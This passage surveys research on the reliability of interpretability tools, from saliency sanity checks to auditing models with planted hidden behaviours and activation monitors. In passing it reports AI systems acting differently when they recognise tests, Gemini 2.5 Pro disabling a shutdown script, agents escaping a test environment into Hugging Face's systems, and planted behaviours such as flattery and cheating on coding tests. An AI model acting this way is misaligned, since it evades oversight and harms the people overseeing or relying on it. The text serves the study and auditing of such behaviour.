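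## How reliable are explanations that read the internals?

Anthropic's readings of test awareness are worth acting on only if the tools behind them are reliable. Their reliability is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what a network was computing, so researchers have mostly built test cases where they know part of the answer. Examples include a network with scrambled weights, which has learned nothing, and a network they trained to rely on a hospital tag.

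### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the heatmap. An edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture, fails this test because it never uses the network. Yet its outlines looked strikingly like some popular heatmaps.

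In the first of two tests, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. That network could only memorise the labels, getting more than 95% of its training images right but doing no better than guessing on new ones. A heatmap that looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one can't be explaining how images relate to their labels.

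The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals on their way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from these two failed methods hardly changed even when every weight was random.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the ranking of pixels by signed score lost its correlation with the original almost at once. The likely reason is that the method multiplies an average gradient by each pixel's distance from the baseline. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, a black baseline, and two random networks with these average gradients:

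| | Average gradients | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.3, −0.7, −0.2, 0.5 | 0, 0, −0.2, 0.5 |
| Second network | −0.6, 0.1, 0.4, −0.3 | 0, 0, 0.4, −0.3 |

Both heatmaps highlight the two bright pixels, but with opposite signs. Someone who sees only how strongly each pixel is highlighted would think the networks agree.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test images usually contained a single object in the middle. Even a random network may respond to that object, because there is nothing else in the image. The heatmaps for the trained and random networks could then match because both are correct.

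So they designed tasks in which the correct heatmaps would differ. In one, each image contained a handwritten digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps differed from those of a random network, but the plain gradient did equally well.

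This reply narrows the 2018 result without overturning it. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps can depend on the weights, but on an ordinary photograph they may still look the same for a trained network and an untrained one, so the user learns little about the network from them. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mainly example heatmaps, though they knew what each one should show.

They also argue that the check is too weak to help choose between methods, since both pass once the task is right. I think it is too weak even to validate a single method, because software that used the weights to generate random noise would pass perfectly. Researchers still rely on the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of a new image model, found that the heatmaps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that the original heatmaps show what the model sees, but the change shows only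 that the heatmaps depend on the weights.

### A fault that the user doesn't suspect

A hospital needs to know whether a heatmap will reveal that the model reading its scans relies on a tag in the images, even if nobody thought to check for tags. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. For some of the networks, they first planted a spurious feature in the training images of one class. The feature was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on it, they took images that lacked the feature and that the network had put in other classes, added the feature, and measured

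spurious score = share of these images that the network now puts in the planted class

They called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every feature and class. Calculating this score only requires querying the network, so anyone who suspected the tag could have found the fault without reading the network's internals.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, TCAV and influence functions. They made the heatmaps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. TCAV scores how much a chosen concept affects a class. Influence functions estimate how much each training image affected the network's result on a given image.

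For the heatmaps, they measured visual similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. They call 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag. The "ideal" heatmap highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against the ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
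| Normal network on tagged images, against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Normal against faulty network, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal against faulty network, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it, somewhat less, when the network didn't use it. For dogs, the difference almost disappeared. Integrated gradients scored 0.79 against the ideal for the faulty network and 0.77 for the normal one. The plain gradient scored 0.71 and 0.76, so it highlighted the tag more clearly in the network that didn't use it. An engineer who trusted these heatmaps would reject sound networks. All four methods performed poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

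The untagged images simulate the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and never sees one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal the fault in this situation. But for three of the four methods, the heatmaps from normal and faulty networks did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 across the tasks, which is weak on their own scale. It is hard to tell whether the fault caused the difference without knowing how much the heatmaps from two normal networks would differ. Even if it did, an engineer usually has no normal network to compare with, and a different-looking heatmap of an untagged hand wouldn't suggest a tag.

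TCAV distinguished the faulty networks from normal ones when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, but not when they tested the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference, as we should expect from a method that scores only the concepts people give it. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Influence functions could also help, since the most influential training images for a tagged image included more tagged ones. But they would help only someone who chose a tagged image and knew what to look for in the results.

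The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge dog classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one of the two groups about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
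|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, people with no explanation rated the faulty and normal models the same, while people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty one a point lower. But their median rating for it was 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital can't rely on mild hesitation to keep a bad model out.

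The study doesn't rule out finding an unsuspected fault. Heatmaps led Lapuschkin and colleagues to a photographer's tag they weren't looking for, although many of their horse photographs carried it, so they were bound to come across it. An engineer with the training data could do the same, at least for a visible fault. The study also tested only image networks, and no methods that intervene on activations.

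### Readable features without learning

Sparse autoencoders were meant to solve part of this problem by listing features that nobody had thought to look for. But Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warned in 2025 that these autoencoders can produce plausible features even from a network with random weights, so they also have trouble with a version of the 2018 check.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose somebody fills in the weights of a layer at random and gets

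h1 = ReLU(0.8·x1 + 0.3·x2), h2 = ReLU(0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2)

The disease sign changes the hidden values by (0.8, 0.1) and the marker by (0.3, 0.9). An autoencoder with these two directions can rebuild the activations of every scan, and the labels "disease sign" and "marker" fit its features perfectly. But the network has learned nothing, so this structure comes from the scans. Similarly, the activations of a language model with random weights still carry information about the current input word.

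A feature's readability is therefore poor evidence that training produced it, and any readability score needs a random network as a comparison. The features of trained networks can still be meaningful, and their defenders can point to interventions, such as the one that changed the publication year Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted. A random network has no correct answer for an intervention to change. But this evidence exists only for features that somebody has tested, and a sparse autoencoder can have millions.

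Autoencoders also leave things out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder of the time into one layer usually made a language model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A popular measure hides this damage:

share of loss recovered = (loss with the layer zeroed − loss with the autoencoder) / (loss with the layer zeroed − original loss)

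If these losses are 10 with the layer zeroed, 2.4 with the autoencoder and 2 originally, the share is 7.6/8, or 95%. That looks excellent only because zeroing a layer does so much damage. In training, the last few tenths of a point take the most compute to remove. In the replies to Bushnaq, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the general point but said it is usually hard to convert a loss into computing power, so the estimate is rough.

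Even a perfect list of features wouldn't make the connections between them easy to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features which never interact on real text can still have large weights between them because they share too few dimensions. In the earlier example, three features share two units, with directions 120 degrees apart. Multiplying the direction (1, 0) by (−0.5, 0.87) gives −0.5, which looks as if the first feature suppresses the second, but this connection has no effect if the two never occur together.

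Investigators can't safely dismiss a connection as interference just because ordinary inputs don't use it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens of ordinary text. Network D's connection from its 30-value pattern to the output also goes unused on every recorded scan, yet it is the one an investigator needs to find.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers also reported in 2025 that several incompatible circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. We can build a case by hand:

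h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2), y = ReLU(h1 + h2) − ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

The network outputs 1 if the disease sign or the marker is present. In every recorded scan, the two are either both present or both absent. An investigator can therefore delete h2 and get the same outputs on these scans, and the remaining circuit seems to show that the network uses the disease sign. Another investigator can delete h1, also get the same outputs, and conclude that the network uses the marker.

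A new scan with inputs (1,0) exposes the mistake, because the marker circuit outputs 0 and the full network outputs 1. But if both hidden units detect the disease sign (h1 = h2 = ReLU(x1)), either can be deleted without changing the output on any scan. The two resulting circuits share no first-layer unit, and since either is enough to produce the output, no further scan can show which is the real one.

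Whether this matters depends on how the explanation is used. Both circuits correctly predict what the network will do, but an engineer who deletes one to remove an ability will find that the ability is still there. Shone and Dunlap found something similar in language models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining individual neurons helped show how.

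The best way to find redundancy that single deletions miss is to test components together. Deleting both units changes the output from 1 to 0. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra component, so nobody can try them all in a large model. It is therefore much easier to support a claim that a circuit is sufficient than a claim that it is the only one.

### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

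Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks because a tool can be useful without being complete. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe the results with some regret in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. They got better at this but couldn't tell how much a lower error mattered, since it would never reach zero.

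Researchers learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it generally didn't. Results were similarly poor when they used such features to make models forget things.

Another disappointment came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than an ordinary steering vector, although people had hoped that they would supply cleaner directions. (The 8% is the rate for an altered model, so it needn't equal the rate in real use.)

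In all these tasks, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, so they could collect examples and calculate a direction from them. Going through a general list of features instead adds errors and may not add anything useful. These results are weak evidence about cases where the target is unknown, and DeepMind's team still considers autoencoders powerful for those. Researchers have used them to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to extract a hidden goal. The DeepMind team reduced its work on autoencoders because the benefits didn't seem to justify the amount of effort the field was putting into them.

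Simpler tools may be enough for some of the remaining uses. Shone and Dunlap found that steering models with single neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Cammarata argues that researchers should study the network directly instead of a second model trained to approximate it.

### Measuring faithfulness when the truth is unknown

These disputes are hard to settle partly because it is hard to score an explanation for faithfulness. Seth and Sankarapu (2025) point out in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that there is usually no correct explanation to compare it with, and that the substitutes for that comparison depend on choices researchers can adjust, even by accident, until a favoured method wins.

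Deletion tests, a common substitute, remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how quickly the output falls. The result depends on the values that replace those features. For network C at (1,1), replacing the marker with 0 leaves the output at 1, while replacing it with −1 lowers the output to 0. A heatmap that ignores the marker looks faithful in the first case and badly wrong in the second.

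The order of changes also matters. Suppose a network outputs 1 if the sign or the marker is present, and adds 0.5 if the patient has a cough. For a patient with all three, the output is 1.5, but one explanation ranks the cough first and another ranks the sign first.

| Test | Cough ranked first | Sign ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top feature from the full input | 1.5 falls to 1.0 | Stays at 1.5 |
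| Add the top feature to an empty input | 0 rises to 0.5 | 0 rises to 1.0 |

The first test favours the cough and the second favours the sign, because the tests address different questions. The two explanations also address different questions, so neither is wrong about the network.

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, make a similar point about comparing kinds of explanation, using an imagined program that scores film reviews. It gives a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". A review that contains "good" and "nice" therefore scores 0.7. Shapley values give "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, because "good" would have counted if "nice" had been missing. An explanation that lists only the words the program used on this review would name "nice" alone, so a test that rewards either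 explanation will penalise the other.

Another test is whether an explanation highlights what a sensible model would use, such as adjectives in a film review. It is close to useless for finding faults. If a network relies on the word "Posting" to recognise atheists, an explanation that correctly highlights that word scores badly.

Interventions on the internals provide stronger evidence, but they can also mislead. Suppose an investigator sets the pattern unit in network D to 1 while the network processes a healthy scan, and the output changes from 0 to 1. This proves that the unit can cause a diagnosis, but the unit caused none of the diagnoses on the recorded scans. An intervention measures what a component would do at the value the investigator chose, so explaining a particular output also requires knowing the value the component actually had.

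The remaining option is to set up the network so that what it uses is known in advance. Adebayo and colleagues did this with the hospital tag by controlling the training data. Camburu and colleagues chose a network whose design limits what it can use. One part of the network selects words from a review, and a second part sees only those words and predicts the reviewer's opinion, so the unselected words seem irrelevant by construction.

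Unselected words can still affect the prediction, because the first part of the network can encode information about them in which words it selects. For example, it might select "very" from "very good" and "not" from "not good", so that "good" matters without ever being selected. The researchers therefore fed the selected words back into the network and kept only reviews for which it selected the same words again. They proved that this check rules out such codes. They also required at least one selected word whose removal clearly changed the prediction. Any explanation that ranked an ignored word above such a word was definitely wrong.

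Tests showed that LIME, SHAP and a third method, L2X, could all make this mistake. In some cases, the top-ranked word had no effect at all. LIME and SHAP only need to query the model, so methods that read the internals aren't the only unreliable ones.

Tests with planted faults can also mislead. Planted faults are often simpler than those that arise naturally, so a tool that finds a bright tag may miss a subtle combination of features. The network may also learn more than the researchers intended. In the tag study, the ideal heatmap highlights only the tag, but a network that relies on the tag may still use the bones. A heatmap that correctly highlighted both would then get a lower score.

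A good score on one question does not guarantee a good score on another. The impossibility theorems apply to integrated gradients even when it scores well on a deletion test.

### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their experience had led them to move from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task that gives a measurable result on today's models, and try the simplest methods first. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach to them, though they don't rule it out.

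The simplest method may not involve the internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to state that shutting down took priority over the task, and the model then always complied. This answered their question, so they did not investigate further.

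According to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the team also acknowledged that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting in complex environments over long chains of thought. Henry connects this to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and as far as their report shows, nobody read the model's activations. This suggests that the tools are far from routine use, but it is not evidence that they would have failed.

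Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that it will crowd out work that produces understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers will drop such work and keep whatever wins if internals-based methods have to beat black-box methods that need fewer resources on a metric. One commenter on DeepMind's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical benefits of their theories before inventing them. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and adds that a task can test understanding. In one such test, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. AuditBench and Pando also use models with planted behaviour.

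I find the objection in *Balancing Rigor and Utility* harder to answer. The paper agrees with the change of direction but asks how researchers would notice that a task had stopped measuring what they cared about. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that could do very well by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. They sensibly recommend looking for such gaps regularly, but researchers, like the engineer with the hospital tag, can only look for gaps that somebody has imagined.

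A year later, in December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had also shifted from a long-term attempt to explain networks fully to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for partial answers had grown. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigating such cases often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation led it to act.

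The two teams differ in how much they expect reading a model's outputs to reveal. DeepMind advises using the internals when simpler methods fail. Anthropic's team expects the simpler methods to fail more often, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Natural language autoencoders, for example, sometimes produce made-up details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. A production monitor processes far more activations than anyone could check that way.

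## Do internals improve predictions of behaviour?

A tool whose output is sometimes made up is still worth using if it helps an investigator do better. Researchers call this improvement uplift. They measure it by giving the same investigator the same task with and without the tool, usually on a model in which they have planted a behaviour.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But the teams differed in their access to both the training data and the weights, so the result doesn't show how much access to the weights helped.

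The model's objective was to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, which grades answers during training. The training data nearly revealed this objective, because it included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share. Some of these were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as an aversion to advising anyone to see a doctor. An auditor who searched the data for "reward model" could find the study almost at once.

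People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, therefore used AI agents as auditors. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. However, Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

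The interpretability tools depended on the training data too. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. Such a search would help little with a real model if the documents that caused its fault were extremely rare, or if no particular documents had caused it.

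### Ten answers and a planted rule

When an auditor can both query a model and read its internals, the queries alone may explain the auditor's success. Zhong and colleagues designed Pando to separate the contributions of queries and internals by controlling each model's descriptions of itself.

They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to make yes/no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each input gave values for ten named fields, such as colour and horsepower. Each copy learned its own rule, a decision tree that applied a sequence of simple tests to between one and four of the fields. A third of the copies also learned to explain their true rule, and another third learned to give a confident explanation based on fields that the rule didn't use. The rest weren't trained to explain their decisions.

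An AI investigator saw ten random inputs with the model's answers, then predicted the model's answers to 90 others. In some runs the investigator also received one tool's output for the same ten inputs, and in others the explanation the model gave when made to continue its answer with "because". The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra information | True explanations | No explanations learned | Misleading explanations |
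|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them predicted their behaviour at least as well as any internals-based tool. The lead of asking over relevance patching is small given the margin of about two points either way on each figure. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, relevance patching helped most and the plain gradient somewhat less. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably improve predictions in any column.

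Relevance patching helped investigators find the right fields more than these accuracies suggest. Zhong and colleagues scored each investigator's proposed rule with F1, which rewards naming the fields that matter and penalises naming others. Among models without explanations, relevance patching raised the score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Much of that gain did not carry over to the predictions because the investigator also had to work out exact thresholds, such as the minimum horsepower. For rules with four fields, investigators predicted only about 57% to 61% of answers correctly, whichever method they used.

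A simple program predicted the models' behaviour well without access to the internals or any explanation. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten answers and let them vote on each new input. It scored 77.1% for models without explanations and 78.5% for those with misleading ones, and the second score is almost the same as that of relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it was built on the fact that the rule was a decision tree. Even so, its success shows that the ten answers contained information the AI investigator had missed. Some of the apparent benefit of the internals may have come from making up for this missed information.

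### How much an internal signal can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the queries and answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has the information in brackets, along with X. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

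The last term, I, is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the queries, the explanation and the new input. If those already determine the answer, I is 0 and no tool can improve the best prediction, however accurately it reads the network.

Suppose an investigator has either network A or network B from the hospital example, considers them equally likely, and has seen the outputs on (0,0) and (1,1). On (1,0), A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, so the investigator will predict that output correctly half the time. The gradient at (1,1) is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so seeing it identifies the network and raises the accuracy to 100%. The information gained is ln 2, or about 0.69, which limits the gain in accuracy to √0.35, or about 0.59. The actual gain of 0.5 is within this limit.

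The gradient would have added nothing if the network had truthfully explained that it uses the disease sign, or if the investigator had queried the network at (1,0).

The limit is loose when the tool provides a little information. If I is 0.005, less than 1% of the information in the example, the formula still allows a gain of five percentage points, about as much as relevance patching added in Pando. The formula is most useful for showing that the gain must be zero when the tool provides no new information.

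It also describes the best possible predictor, whereas a real investigator can benefit from a tool that only repeats something it overlooked. The two also differ in how they can use misleading explanations. These explanations never named a field that the true rule used, so a predictor that knew this could have ruled out the fields they named. The AI investigator didn't know this and often trusted the explanations. It included the wrongly named fields in 21.8% of cases, compared with 15.2% expected by chance, and its predictions were slightly worse than with no explanation.

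### Which field is present and which field matters

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores each tool gave to individual fields in 80 of the car-buying models. For the five fields with only two possible values, they calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which field was scored and how much on whether the rule used it.

| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Further variation explained by whether the rule uses it |
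|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Gradient | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens, for example, might give colour a high score in every model, including those that ignore colour. Such a score shows that the model encodes the field, but not that the field affects the decision, as with the marker in network C's second hidden unit.

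Better engineering of the existing tools didn't help much. Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent try to improve their methods for about 25 hours, over 78 experiments. The agent's best method predicted answers one or two percentage points more accurately than relevance patching, and most of these gains were within the margin of error. The agent tried and discarded more than 45 ideas, including using attention weights and hidden states, but found no new kind of signal.

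Zhong and colleagues regard Pando as an easy case, so they expect tools that fail on it to struggle with real audits. The task in Pando is to identify which of ten named inputs determines a yes/no answer, and gradients are designed to answer that kind of question. A tool that describes a model's broader goals could fail at this task and still be useful elsewhere, so the inference is weaker for such tools.

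The investigator also couldn't choose its queries. If it could, it might have changed one field at a time and checked whether the answer changed, which takes ten queries for an input with ten fields. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting investigators choose their queries as a next step. Pando shows that gradients help when queries are scarce and random, but it doesn't show that they help an auditor who can choose queries.

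### Hidden behaviours in larger models

AuditBench did let the investigator experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered users, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some praised the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The models rarely admitted to these behaviours when asked.

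The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to the model and set its system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten behaviours it suspected, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations or weights. Another language model wrote many varied pieces of text, which the model under investigation continued as plain documents instead of replying as an assistant. Two similar tools scored 53.2% and 51.6%. One made the model write the user's next message, and the other supplied the first words of the model's reply.

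Without the second language model, the investigator had to write its own inputs for these three methods, and it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, it never used the method.

These tools are black-box, but they need an interface that continues raw text or lets the auditor write part of the reply, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. Plain-text continuation worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, with success rates above 80%, possibly because those models were continuing text much like their training text. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations.

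The benefit of internals-based tools also depended on how the models were trained. For models trained on documents and less resistant to confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For similar models trained on conversations, the average hardly changed. For the models most resistant to confessing, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. In the hardest group, the largest gain over chat from any kind of tool was only 2.1 points.

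The averages hide some cases where internals helped. One group of models criticised proposed AI regulations whenever specific laws came up. Using chat alone, the investigator discovered this about one of the models in only one of 16 runs. That rose to eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about AI governance prompted the investigator to ask about policy, and to 14 with activation oracles. But two of the black-box tools reached 15, so internals weren't the only way to find the behaviour.

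None of the internals-based tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write the user's messages helped, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained.

### Good evidence, worse investigations

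Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without improving the investigation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder provided a good clue by showing features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this form of cheating.

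Other tools misled the investigator. One changed the model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered model often reported faults it didn't have. The investigator spent its time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

Black-box evidence can distract an investigator too. Petri, an automated tool for testing AI behaviour, supplied summaries of earlier conversations with each model. With these summaries, the investigator succeeded in identifying models that gave in to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But its success in identifying models with strong views on animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. It relied on the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own.

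These results measure how well a particular AI investigator used each tool. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. They also had to heavily filter the raw output of several internals-based tools before an investigator could use it.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

A company investigating its own model often wants to explain behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of such behaviours with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). They judged explanations by how well they help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed this standard, called counterfactual simulatability, in 2023.

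In one example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script. The call randomNum(10, 2) in the script returned numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", may have caused the error. If so, renaming them should prevent it. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", wrong answers fell from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30.

CHIVE uses an AI agent to find unexpected behaviours in this way and test possible causes by editing the prompt. It also produces edits that look promising but have little effect. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the frequency changed by at most 15. They left out edits that fell in between.

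They then gave other AI models the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads activations. The table shows their AUC on 1,294 edits for Gemma. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
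| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved predictions, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B. Neither making more tool requests nor reading more word positions at once changed the result for Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help.

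### The missing link between cause and behaviour

The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they didn't connect the two. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that did change Gemma's behaviour. Only three of these edits (0.6%) had a description stating that the edited feature caused the behaviour. The share was still only 1.2% when the researchers checked the descriptions for every word, so the predictor's choice of words to examine doesn't explain the low rate.

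Weaker clues were more common. Descriptions gave some support to the proposed cause for 47% of edits that worked and 30% of those that didn't. But adding these clues to a prediction based on the conversation improved its AUC by only 0.001, because most of the information in them was already apparent from the text.

The predictor also seems to have treated the absence of a connection in the explanation as evidence that none existed. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that worked and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

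Individual descriptions could help or mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent optimisation. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned that idea but never the surrounding code, which correctly suggested that Gemma would make the same mistake if the surrounding code were removed. In another, a user asked about the goals that streamers on the video site Twitch set themselves, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not affect the lookup.

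Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can query Gemma can answer these questions by making the edit. They use the task as a stand-in for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether unspoken suspicion of a test changed a model's behaviour. Poor results on questions with known answers suggest that a tool will also struggle with the harder ones, although it might be worse at detecting the influence of a word in the prompt than at detecting a suspicion the model forms.

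They also tested whether a model has special knowledge of its own behaviour. Training Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would affect its answers greatly improved its predictions. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, and the result was the same when both models were trained to predict Llama. The training seems to have taught the models how the target behaves rather than how to consult their own internals.

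### Reading a hidden motive

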